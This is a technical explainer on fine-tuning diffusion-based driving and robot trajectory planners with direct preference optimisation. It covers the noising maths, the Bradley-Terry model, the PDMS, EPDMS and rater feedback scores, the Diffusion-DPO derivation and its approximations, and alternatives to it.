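# Direct preference optimisation for diffusion-based trajectory planners

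## Diffusion planners, preference labels and driving scores

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on pairs of outputs in which a judge has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) devised it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Other researchers have since applied it to trajectory planners, which output the future positions, states or actions a vehicle or robot should follow. A diffusion planner is a trajectory planner that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a usable path remains.

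Diffusion planners are fine-tuned because they first learn by imitating recorded expert trajectories, and a planner can stay very close to the recording and still hit something. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In overtaking, a path that departs only slightly from the human driver's can leave the lane and cause a collision, yet its training penalty is small because the distance is small. In emergency braking, stopping a metre short of where the human stopped is usually harmless, while stopping a metre beyond may cause a rear-end collision, but mean squared error gives both the same penalty. The DriveDPO planner selects from a fixed set of trajectories and is not a diffusion model, but the same problem applies to diffusion planners, which also train on a symmetric squared error with no term for collisions. A preference label can supply the missing information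 because it can rank two paths that are equally close to the recording.

### From noise to a plan

A plan is an array of numbers. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner in which each column is one moment in time and holds the robot's state and action. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving planner with one row for the car and one for each of the nearest vehicles, so it predicts their movements while it plans the car's. Each entry holds a position and the sine and cosine of a heading, and a separate controller works out the steering and acceleration. These arrays are small. A four-second plan with a waypoint every half second, each with two coordinates and a heading, has 24 numbers.

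Training starts by spoiling good trajectories. The recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who worked on images. Call the recorded trajectory $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise to it in $K$ small steps, the step numbered $k$ having variance $v_k$. Write $\alpha_k = 1 - v_k$, and let $\bar\alpha_k$ be the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $k$. Then a single formula gives the noised trajectory at any level, without running through the steps before it:

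$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with variances rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, less than one per cent of the original amplitude remains.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to guess which noise went in. It receives the noised trajectory, the noise level and a description $c$ of the scene (lanes, other vehicles, the route), and training minimises the squared error of its guess:

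$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,k,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

Each training step draws a recording, a noise level and some noise, mixes the noise into the recording at that level, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This loss is a simplified form of a bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Ho and colleagues dropped the bound's weights on the different noise levels because the samples were better without them. Having only a bound matters for preference tuning because DPO's loss requires the probability of a particular trajectory, which a diffusion planner does not provide directly. Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to diffusion models, uses denoising errors instead.

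To produce a plan, the planner draws an array of pure noise $x_K$ and works backwards from $k = K$ to $k = 1$:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c)\right) + \sigma_k z,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, absent from the last step, and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. Every moment of the plan takes shape together; the planner does not write out the first second and then the next. Diffuser also overwrites the first state with the robot's actual state after each denoising step, so that the plan begins where the robot is. The robot carries out the first action and the whole procedure starts again. Different starting noise can lead to different plans for the same scene, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it, and this variety is a large part of the appeal. A planner that outputs a single best guess may settle on an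 average of the two, which is to drive into the van.

Some planners predict something other than the noise. The network in Zheng and colleagues' planner outputs the clean trajectory. Given $x_k$ and $k$, the noising formula converts either into the other, so the two losses differ only in how they weight the noise levels. Flow-matching planners learn a velocity that carries noise towards data along a continuous path. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as views of the same object, a velocity field that changes over time.

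Most of this work started from Diffuser. In *Diffusion Model for Planning*, Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024) found 41 relevant papers up to May 2024, with faster growth from 2023. According to *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026), driving researchers applied diffusion to forecasting the behaviour of other road users, simulating traffic and planning, but the many denoising steps remained an obstacle to real-time use. *DiffusionDrive* (2025) cut the number of steps to two and ran at 45 frames per second on a single graphics card. Zheng and colleagues showed that a diffusion planner could drive in simulation without hand-written rules to refine its output. By February 2026, the planner in *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) was running on a real vehicle in six urban scenarios, after reinforcement learning (not DPO) to make it safer.

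### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two trajectories for the same situation, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The judge may be a person, a rule-based score or another model. To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how labels arise, and nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every trajectory has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of the judge choosing $a$ over $b$ is

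$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist. Plan A, which slows down and leaves room, scores 2, and plan B, which squeezes past, scores 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will choose A. A difference of 3 would raise this to 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labels determine only the differences between scores. Fitting the scores means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B.

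Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this model to chess Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts who wins. They applied it to one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Raters could also call a tie or decline to compare a pair, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. As the gap between two clips widens, the formula alone gives a mistaken label almost no probability, but people keep making mistakes at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the model's confidence at 95 per cent.

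The older way to use such comparisons has two stages. First a separate network, the reward model, learns scores that fit the labels. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the planner, or policy, to earn a high predicted score. Christiano and colleagues ran both at once, with new clips going to the raters as the policy changed, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of a non-expert's feedback was enough for most of their tasks. Later work on language models added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In a planner's terms, the aim is to maximise

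$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the planner in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference planner (a frozen copy from before preference fine-tuning), KL measures how far apart their distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving apart. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among outputs that the reward model can judge accurately, and it preserves variety. They also object to the expense of the whole arrangement, which needs several networks and constant sampling during training. DPO starts from the same objective and does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, training directly on the pairs.

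So what does it mean for a planner to "prefer" one trajectory? Only that it makes that trajectory more probable. Nothing follows about wants or aims inside the network. In DPO the relevant quantity is a comparison with the reference planner, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}.$$

A simplified example treats each whole manoeuvre as a single trajectory. At a junction, the reference planner yields in 40 samples out of 100 and the tuned planner yields in 70, so yielding has an implicit reward of 0.56β. Going first falls from 60 samples to 30, which gives it an implicit reward of −0.69β. A manoeuvre that rose from one sample in 100 to two would have an implicit reward of +0.69β, higher than that of yielding, although the car would still hardly ever perform it. A high implicit reward is therefore a poor guide to what the planner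 will usually do.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Whether the change is an improvement depends on the test. In open-loop testing, the planner produces a single plan from a recorded scene, and an evaluator scores it. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives and has to replan from the states its own actions lead to, so small errors can build up. Closed-loop tests better reflect how a planner would drive, but Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that road tests are risky and can't be repeated exactly, while simulators are either unrealistic or need a lot of computation.

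The traditional open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the plan and the path the human drove. It penalises a safe plan that passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the human. It can also reward planners that don't perceive their surroundings. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, are trivial straight driving, and that a network given only the car's own motion reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on it. When Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners, displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. This is good evidence against using displacement error to choose between planners, and it also weakens the case for training planners to minimise distance to the recorded path.

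### PDMS and its extended version

NAVSIM is a benchmark that stays open-loop but replaces distance with simulated consequences. It gives the planner a real recorded scene and takes back one four-second plan. A simulated controller follows the plan at ten steps per second while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The planner gets no second look. For this reason *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reading the result as a measure of long-horizon closed-loop driving. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

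$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC (no at-fault collision) sets the whole score to zero if the car is at fault for hitting a road user, and halves it if the car is at fault for hitting a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) sets the whole score to zero if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time-to-collision) falls from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, keeping its current speed and heading would bring the car too close to a collision. C (comfort) is a pass or fail on acceleration and jerk.

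A plan that passes both gates, with full marks for time-to-collision and comfort and progress of 0.8, scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. Raising progress to 0.9 gives 0.958. If the first plan failed on time-to-collision, its score would drop to 0.5. If it instead hit a static object, with everything else unchanged, it would score 0.458. The formula holds for individual scenes, and *S2Planner* cautions against applying it to dataset averages. For example, if the car collides in one scene and leaves the road in another, both scenes score zero, but the average for each gate is 0.5 and the formula would return up to 0.25.

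Papers often multiply PDMS by 100. On that scale, *DiffusionDrive* reported 88.1 and Shang and colleagues reported 90.0, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The human score partly reflects how scenes were selected, because *NAVSIM* removed scenes where the human scored below 80, as well as easy scenes where holding speed and heading scored above 80. By September 2026, *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had measured 94.8 for a planner called DrivoR. This equals the human score but doesn't show that DrivoR drives as well as a human.

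The extended score, EPDMS, adds gates and terms.

| Component | Possible values | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0, ½, 1 | gate | gate |
| Drivable area | 0, 1 | gate | gate |
| Driving direction | 0, ½, 1 | none | gate |
| Traffic lights | 0, 1 | none | gate |
| Progress | 0 to 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| Time-to-collision | 0, 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
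| Lane keeping | 0, 1 | none | weight 2 |
| Comfort | 0, 1 | one term, weight 2 | two terms, weight 2 each |

The plan with progress of 0.8 and full marks elsewhere now scores 15/16, or 0.938, so the two scales are not interchangeable. In Cao and colleagues' version, EPDMS also does not penalise a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene, such as crossing into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Their test first scores the original plan, then scores new plans from artificially rendered views near where the first plan ended, giving most weight to the nearest views, and multiplies the results of the two stages. The correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Some published EPDMS figures come from this procedure and others only from rescoring existing plans with the new formula. Zhu and colleagues mark the difference.

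### The rater feedback score

Both of these scores require the position and future motion of every object, which are hard to supply for a flock of birds. The road-departure gate also gives zero to a driver who swerves onto the verge to avoid a crash. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built the rater feedback score (RFS) for such cases, using a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments that show rare situations. Each test scene has three trajectories that human raters scored from 0 to 10, and RFS measures how well a new plan matches one of them.

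The comparison takes place at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds into the plan. Around each rated trajectory lies a rectangular trust region. At 3 seconds it allows an error of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways, and at 5 seconds 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Those figures apply to trajectories that start at 11 metres per second or more, and they shrink to half at walking pace. A plan inside the region receives the rater's score $s$ in full. Outside, the score decays:

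$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\{m-1,\;0\}},$$

where $m$ is the error divided by the allowance, taking whichever direction is worse. RFS keeps the best result among the three trajectories at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan follows a trajectory rated 8, at full speed, and no other rated trajectory fits better. At 3 seconds the plan is inside the region and scores 8. At 5 seconds it is 2.34 metres off to the side, 1.3 times the allowance, and scores 8 × 0.1^0.3, or about 4. The average of the two scores gives an RFS of about 6.

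Like displacement error, RFS is an open-loop score, but it ranks planners differently. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two, and one entry with one of the lowest displacement errors had a much lower RFS than most of its rivals. The RFS scores are close together. The two diffusion planners they describe in detail scored 7.72 and 7.78, and the best planner of any kind in that group scored 7.99. The 4-point floor probably accounts for some of this, since even a plan that turns right where every rated trajectory turns left gets 4 points.

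## Deriving the preference loss for trajectories

DPO needs no separate reward model because the best planner for any given reward has an exact formula. Inverting this formula gives the reward for which a given planner would be best. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues holds unchanged when $x$ is a trajectory and $c$ is a scene.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

For a single scene, the KL penalty in DPO's objective is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the planner's own trajectories. The objective is therefore to maximise

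$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x,c)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta},\qquad Z(c)=\int \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}\,dx,$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is

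$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)-\log Z(c).$$

$Z(c)$ does not depend on the planner, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best planner is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are the reference planner's, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

In the junction example, the reference planner yields in 40 samples out of 100. If yielding earns 1.25 more reward than going first, then with $\beta=1$ the odds of yielding grow by a factor of $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.5, and the optimal planner yields 70% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ it yields 89% of the time, and with $\beta=2$ only 55%. A small $\beta$ can make training unstable, as Lai and colleagues warn. Rare manoeuvres are hard to promote because the reward advantage multiplies their odds under the reference planner, which are already low. A manoeuvre that appears in one sample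 in 10,000 needs a reward advantage of $9.2\beta$ to reach an even chance.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is a nuisance, because computing $Z(c)$ would mean adding up over every possible trajectory. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both trajectories in a preference pair belong to the same scene, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels. (This is why a pair has to share a situation.) Putting the planner in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ leaves the DPO loss, with $x^w$ for the preferred trajectory and $x^l$ for the rejected one:

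$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that the rewards come from the planner's own log ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log ratios can express any reward function, up to an added term that depends only on the scene, as long as the reference model gives every output some probability. That term cancels in comparisons within a scene, so restricting rewards to this form loses nothing.

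Before training, the tuned and reference planners are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Each gradient step raises the probability of $x^w$ and lowers that of $x^l$, weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x^l)-\hat r(x^w))$. If the implicit reward of $x^l$ is 2 points higher than that of $x^w$, the sigmoid is 0.88. If it is 2 points lower, the sigmoid is 0.12, and the pair has little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a language model without this weighting, it degenerated into repeating one word.

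The algebra so far is exact, but it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge's preferences and that training reaches the optimum. A finite set of pairs also determines much less than a full reward function would. The loss constrains only the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both trajectories become less likely.

### Why a diffusion planner has no ready probability

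A diffusion planner reaches a finished trajectory through a long series of noisy ones, and many different series could end in the same place. The probability in the DPO loss is the total over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_K.$$

Each factor is a simple Gaussian, but with 1,000 denoising steps and a plan of 24 numbers the integral has 24,000 variables.

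One can calculate the probability without this integral by following the differential equation that describes denoising without fresh noise and tracking how it stretches or squeezes the space around the trajectory. Lai and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computation for training, and add that gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through the whole sampling process. The computation grows with the size of the output, so a 24-number plan should need less than an image. Still, every training step would have to solve the equation for both trajectories in the pair.

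### Diffusion-DPO

In 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues found a substitute that needs less computation, for models that generate images from text. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, works with whole denoising paths instead of finished outputs. A path $x_{0:K}$ runs from pure noise $x_K$ to the finished trajectory $x_0$. If each path has its own reward and the KL penalty applies to paths instead of trajectories, the earlier derivation still holds. The implicit reward of a path is then $\beta\log\left(\pi_\theta(x_{0:K}\mid c)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:K}\mid c)\right)$, again up to a constant that cancels.

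The path penalty is at least as large as the penalty it replaces. It can discourage a change in how the planner denoises even if the finished trajectories would be the same, so a given $\beta$ may constrain the planner more than intended.

A path's probability, unlike a trajectory's, is a plain product of Gaussians, so its log ratio is a sum over steps. The starting noise drops out because it has the same distribution under both planners. For a pair, step $k$ contributes

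$$d_k=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w_{k-1}\mid x^w_k,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{k-1}\mid x^w_k,c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l_{k-1}\mid x^l_k,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{k-1}\mid x^l_k,c)},$$

and the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k\right]\right)\right],$$

where the inner average covers all the paths by which the tuned planner could have arrived at the two labelled trajectories. This is still impractical. Nobody knows how to sample those paths cheaply, their distribution shifts whenever the network changes, and each one needs hundreds or thousands of network evaluations.

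**One noise level at a time.** The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average value is at least as large as its value at the average. Moving the averages outside it therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. The sum over steps is $K$ times an average over a randomly chosen step, so that average can move outside too:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k\right)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[-\log\sigma(\beta K d_k)\right].$$

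Training can now draw one noise level per pair and ignore the rest of the path, but the bound can be loose. Suppose there are only two noise levels, and $\beta K d_k$ is 3 at one and −1 at the other. The average is 1, which gives a true loss of 0.31, while the bound averages the two separate losses and gives 0.68. The bound therefore penalises a planner that ranks the pair correctly overall but wrongly at one noise level more heavily than the true loss does. Lowering the bound also lowers the ceiling on the true loss, but the true loss can still rise at some training steps.

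Diffusion-DPO adds noise to a labelled trajectory with the formula used in ordinary diffusion training, and uses the result in place of a point on the planner's own denoising path. This would be exact if the planner's denoising perfectly reversed the noising. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the expression is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original loss. The mismatch is likely to be worst for trajectories the planner would rarely produce, which may include a human driver's response to an unusual situation.

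Two papers on image models criticise this substitution. According to *Inversion-DPO* (2025), the substitution introduces large estimation errors. Its method avoids them by running a deterministic sampler backwards to recover a path for each image. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that the resulting training signal is only approximate. They fine-tuned one model on preferred images and another on rejected images, then used the two models' denoising predictions as targets. In controlled comparisons, these targets worked better than those from added noise, which suggests that the approximation worsens results, at least for images.

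**Denoising errors in place of log probabilities.** The planner's denoising step is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$. Given the clean trajectory, the noising process also implies a Gaussian for $x_{k-1}$, and its mean is the same expression with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the prediction. The tuned and reference planners use the same variance, so averaging the log ratio over $x_{k-1}$ leaves only squared errors:

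$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{k-1}\mid x_k,c)}\right]=-\lambda_k\left(e_\theta-e_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),\qquad e_\theta=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,c)\rVert^2,$$

with $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ defined in the same way for the reference planner and

$$\lambda_k=\frac{(1-\alpha_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2\,\alpha_k(1-\bar\alpha_k)}.$$

The loss treats a trajectory as more probable under the tuned planner than under the reference planner if the tuned planner more accurately predicts the noise added to the trajectory.

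Most implementations then replace $\lambda_k$ with a constant. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and $\sigma_k^2=v_k$, the exact weight is about 0.5 at the lowest noise level and 0.01 at the highest. Compared with the derivation, a constant therefore gives the noisiest level about fifty times as much weight relative to the cleanest. Even so, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, found that the implicit rewards of an image model were too small at the noisy levels, where the overall composition takes shape. They increased the weight there and let the reference model change during training. Together, the two changes raised the average win rate over the original model from 69% to 79% on one set of prompts.

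### The final loss and a training step

Collecting $\beta$, $K$ and $\lambda_k$ into one scaling factor $s$ gives the loss that people actually use:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(s\left[(e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}-e^w_\theta)+(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]\right)\right].$$

The first bracket measures how much the tuned planner has improved at denoising the preferred trajectory, and the second measures how much worse it has become at denoising the rejected one.

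Suppose $s=5$. On the noised preferred trajectory the tuned planner's error is 0.80 and the reference planner's is 0.90. On the rejected trajectory the errors are 1.10 and 1.00. The argument of the sigmoid is

$$5\times\left[(0.90-0.80)+(1.10-1.00)\right]=1.0,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$, down from 0.693 before training. An error of 0.95 on the preferred trajectory and 1.25 on the rejected one would give exactly the same loss, although the planner would have become worse at both.

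One training step looks like this:

```
given: planner net, frozen copy ref, scaling factor s,
       noise schedule abar[1..K]

for each pair (scene c, preferred xw, rejected xl) in the batch:
    k   = random integer from 1 to K
    eps = Gaussian noise with the shape of one trajectory

    xw_k = sqrt(abar[k]) * xw + sqrt(1 - abar[k]) * eps
    xl_k = sqrt(abar[k]) * xl + sqrt(1 - abar[k]) * eps

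    ew = mean((eps - net(xw_k, k, c))^2)
    el = mean((eps - net(xl_k, k, c))^2)

    with gradients switched off:
        ew_ref = mean((eps - ref(xw_k, k, c))^2)
        el_ref = mean((eps - ref(xl_k, k, c))^2)

    margin = s * ((ew_ref - ew) + (el - el_ref))
    loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))

average the losses over the batch and take one gradient step on net
```

Trajectories need to be normalised as they were in the planner's original training. Both members of the pair receive the same noise at the same level, as in VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), the documentation of a training library for image models. Sharing the noise makes the comparison less random. The method's main attraction is that the step takes four network evaluations and generates no trajectories.

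VeRL-Omni's version of the loss applies to a flow-matching planner with small changes. The noised trajectory is $(1-\sigma_t)x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\sigma_t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the errors measure how far the network's velocity is from $\epsilon-x_0$. A planner that predicts clean trajectories can use the error in that prediction instead. If the planner also predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, as Zheng and colleagues' planner does, its designers have to decide whether the loss includes the errors for those vehicles. If the preference label concerns only the car's own path, that is a reason to exclude them.

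Published values of the scaling factor $\beta$ are not comparable because the formulas and programs that use it differ. VeRL-Omni sets it to 2,000 by default and to 100 in an example recipe. *PrefPI* (2026), which tested Diffusion-DPO as a baseline on robots, used 1. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) settled on 0.1 for a driving planner and added an imitation term, without which training collapsed. Some formulas include $K$ or a factor of one half, and others do not. Some programs average the squared error over the entries of the trajectory and others sum it, which alone changes $s$ by a factor of 24 for a plan of 24 numbers.

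The loss trains the network to predict the true noise on the preferred trajectory, but on the rejected one it only pushes the prediction away from the true noise, and most directions away from a bad plan do not lead to a good one. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the loss can push samples off the data manifold, the region where realistic outputs lie. For a planner, that would mean paths that no vehicle could follow. The PrefPI paper reports that plain Diffusion-DPO was unstable over repeated rounds of training, and it caps the reward for predicting the noise on rejected trajectories less accurately.

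These problems also occur in small models. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane and marked half the clusters as preferred. Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution, and after long training the model lost some of the clusters it should have kept. Since the labels were clean and the data simple, the training method caused these failures, rather than errors by the preference judge.

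### Other ways to get a usable probability

One alternative keeps the diffusion planner but treats denoising as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions. The state is the scene together with the current noisy trajectory, the action is the next, slightly cleaner trajectory, and the reward is given at the end. Each decision is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to calculate. D3PO, an image method that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, saves each sample's denoising path and applies the DPO loss to each step.

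Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) extended the idea to robots in *RoDiF*, a paper mainly about coping with wrong labels. Robot decisions involve two sequences of steps, the denoising steps within each action and the actions within each episode. Vatsa et al. treat an entire denoising path as a single action and add up its log ratios over all $K$ steps. This avoids both the random noise level and the added-noise approximation, which they argue introduces bias. An earlier robot method, in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), used an approximation and added a regulariser to keep the policy near its data.

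With ten denoising steps, the exact calculation needs 40 network evaluations per pair instead of four. The sampler also has to add fresh noise at every step, because a deterministic step has no density to compare. The method needs the denoising path as well as the trajectory, so a recording of a human driver can be used as the preferred example only if someone reconstructs a path for it. Even then, the calculation gives the exact probability of one path, not of the trajectory.

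Robots add a further complication because labelling every action is laborious. Vatsa and colleagues have people label whole episodes instead, and make the strong assumption that each action in the preferred episode is likely to be better than the corresponding action in the rejected one. If a robot arm reaches well but then drops the cup in a rejected episode, the loss also discourages the reaching. The two episodes also soon arrive at different states, where the normalising terms no longer cancel automatically. The loss remains valid if people judge each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's expected performance from that state.

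Other planners avoid the problem by design. Some, like the one in *DriveDPO*, choose from a fixed set of candidate trajectories. The network scores every candidate, and a softmax turns the scores $g_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(x_i\mid c)=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{g_j}}.$$

The sum has a finite number of terms, so the original DPO loss applies without approximation. However, the planner can only produce trajectories in the set, so a labelled trajectory that falls between two candidates has to be matched to one of them. This matching may erase a judge's preference for slightly more clearance.

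A planner can also write out its trajectory as a sequence of tokens, as a language model writes words. Each token stands for a small movement or a cell on a grid, and the planner predicts each one from those before it:

$$\log\pi_\theta(x\mid c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. An eight-waypoint plan with one token per waypoint requires summing eight numbers, all of which the network already computes. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) also notes that the log ratio is easy to compute for language models that generate token by token but intractable for diffusion models. Using tokens loses some precision in the positions, and the planner has to fix the first second of the plan before it generates the next.

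These differences affect how far results transfer. An experiment with a token or fixed-set planner can show whether DPO suits driving preferences, but it cannot show the errors caused by Diffusion-DPO's approximations, because such planners don't use those approximations.

### Labels on noisy trajectories

A judge compares finished trajectories, but Diffusion-DPO trains on noised ones and gives each the label of the trajectory it came from. This assumes that the label still holds after noise is added. The derivation introduces this assumption when it samples a random noise level, because the resulting bound applies the label at every level separately, whereas the path loss required only that all the steps together favour the preferred trajectory.

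This does little harm at the highest noise levels if both trajectories in the pair are given the same noise. The noised trajectories then differ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,(x_0^w-x_0^l)$, so plans that end three metres apart become inputs that differ by less than three centimetres. The network has to predict the same noise from almost the same input, and the two halves of the gradient nearly cancel. At intermediate levels, the inputs differ enough that the halves no longer nearly cancel, but the outcome may not yet be determined.

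Ren and colleagues make the objection precise by arguing that the value of a noisy sample is the average reward over all the outputs that denoising could produce from it, and that a single finished output is only one draw from those possibilities. Suppose that half-denoised plan A becomes a safe trajectory in 30% of runs and plan B in 60%. B is the better starting point, but there is a 12% chance that A turns out safe and B does not, against a 42% chance of the reverse. Among the pairs with one safe and one unsafe result, 22% would therefore have a label that favours A. In this example, the copied labels behave like noise that more data could average out. When Ren and colleagues scored an image model's intermediate samples, the order of a pair sometimes conflicted with the order of the finished images.

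They also object to the direction of the update in D3PO. The two halves of a pair start from different noisy inputs, $x_k^w$ and $x_k^l$. If the network responds to parameter changes in much the same way at both, the update follows

$$(x_{k-1}^w-x_{k-1}^l)+\left(\mu_\theta(x_k^l)-\mu_\theta(x_k^w)\right),$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean of the model's next step. The first part points towards the preferred sample and the second towards the rejected one. This certainly weakens the update, but it reverses the direction only when the second part is larger. Diffusion-DPO also compares different noisy inputs, so a similar effect can arise there.

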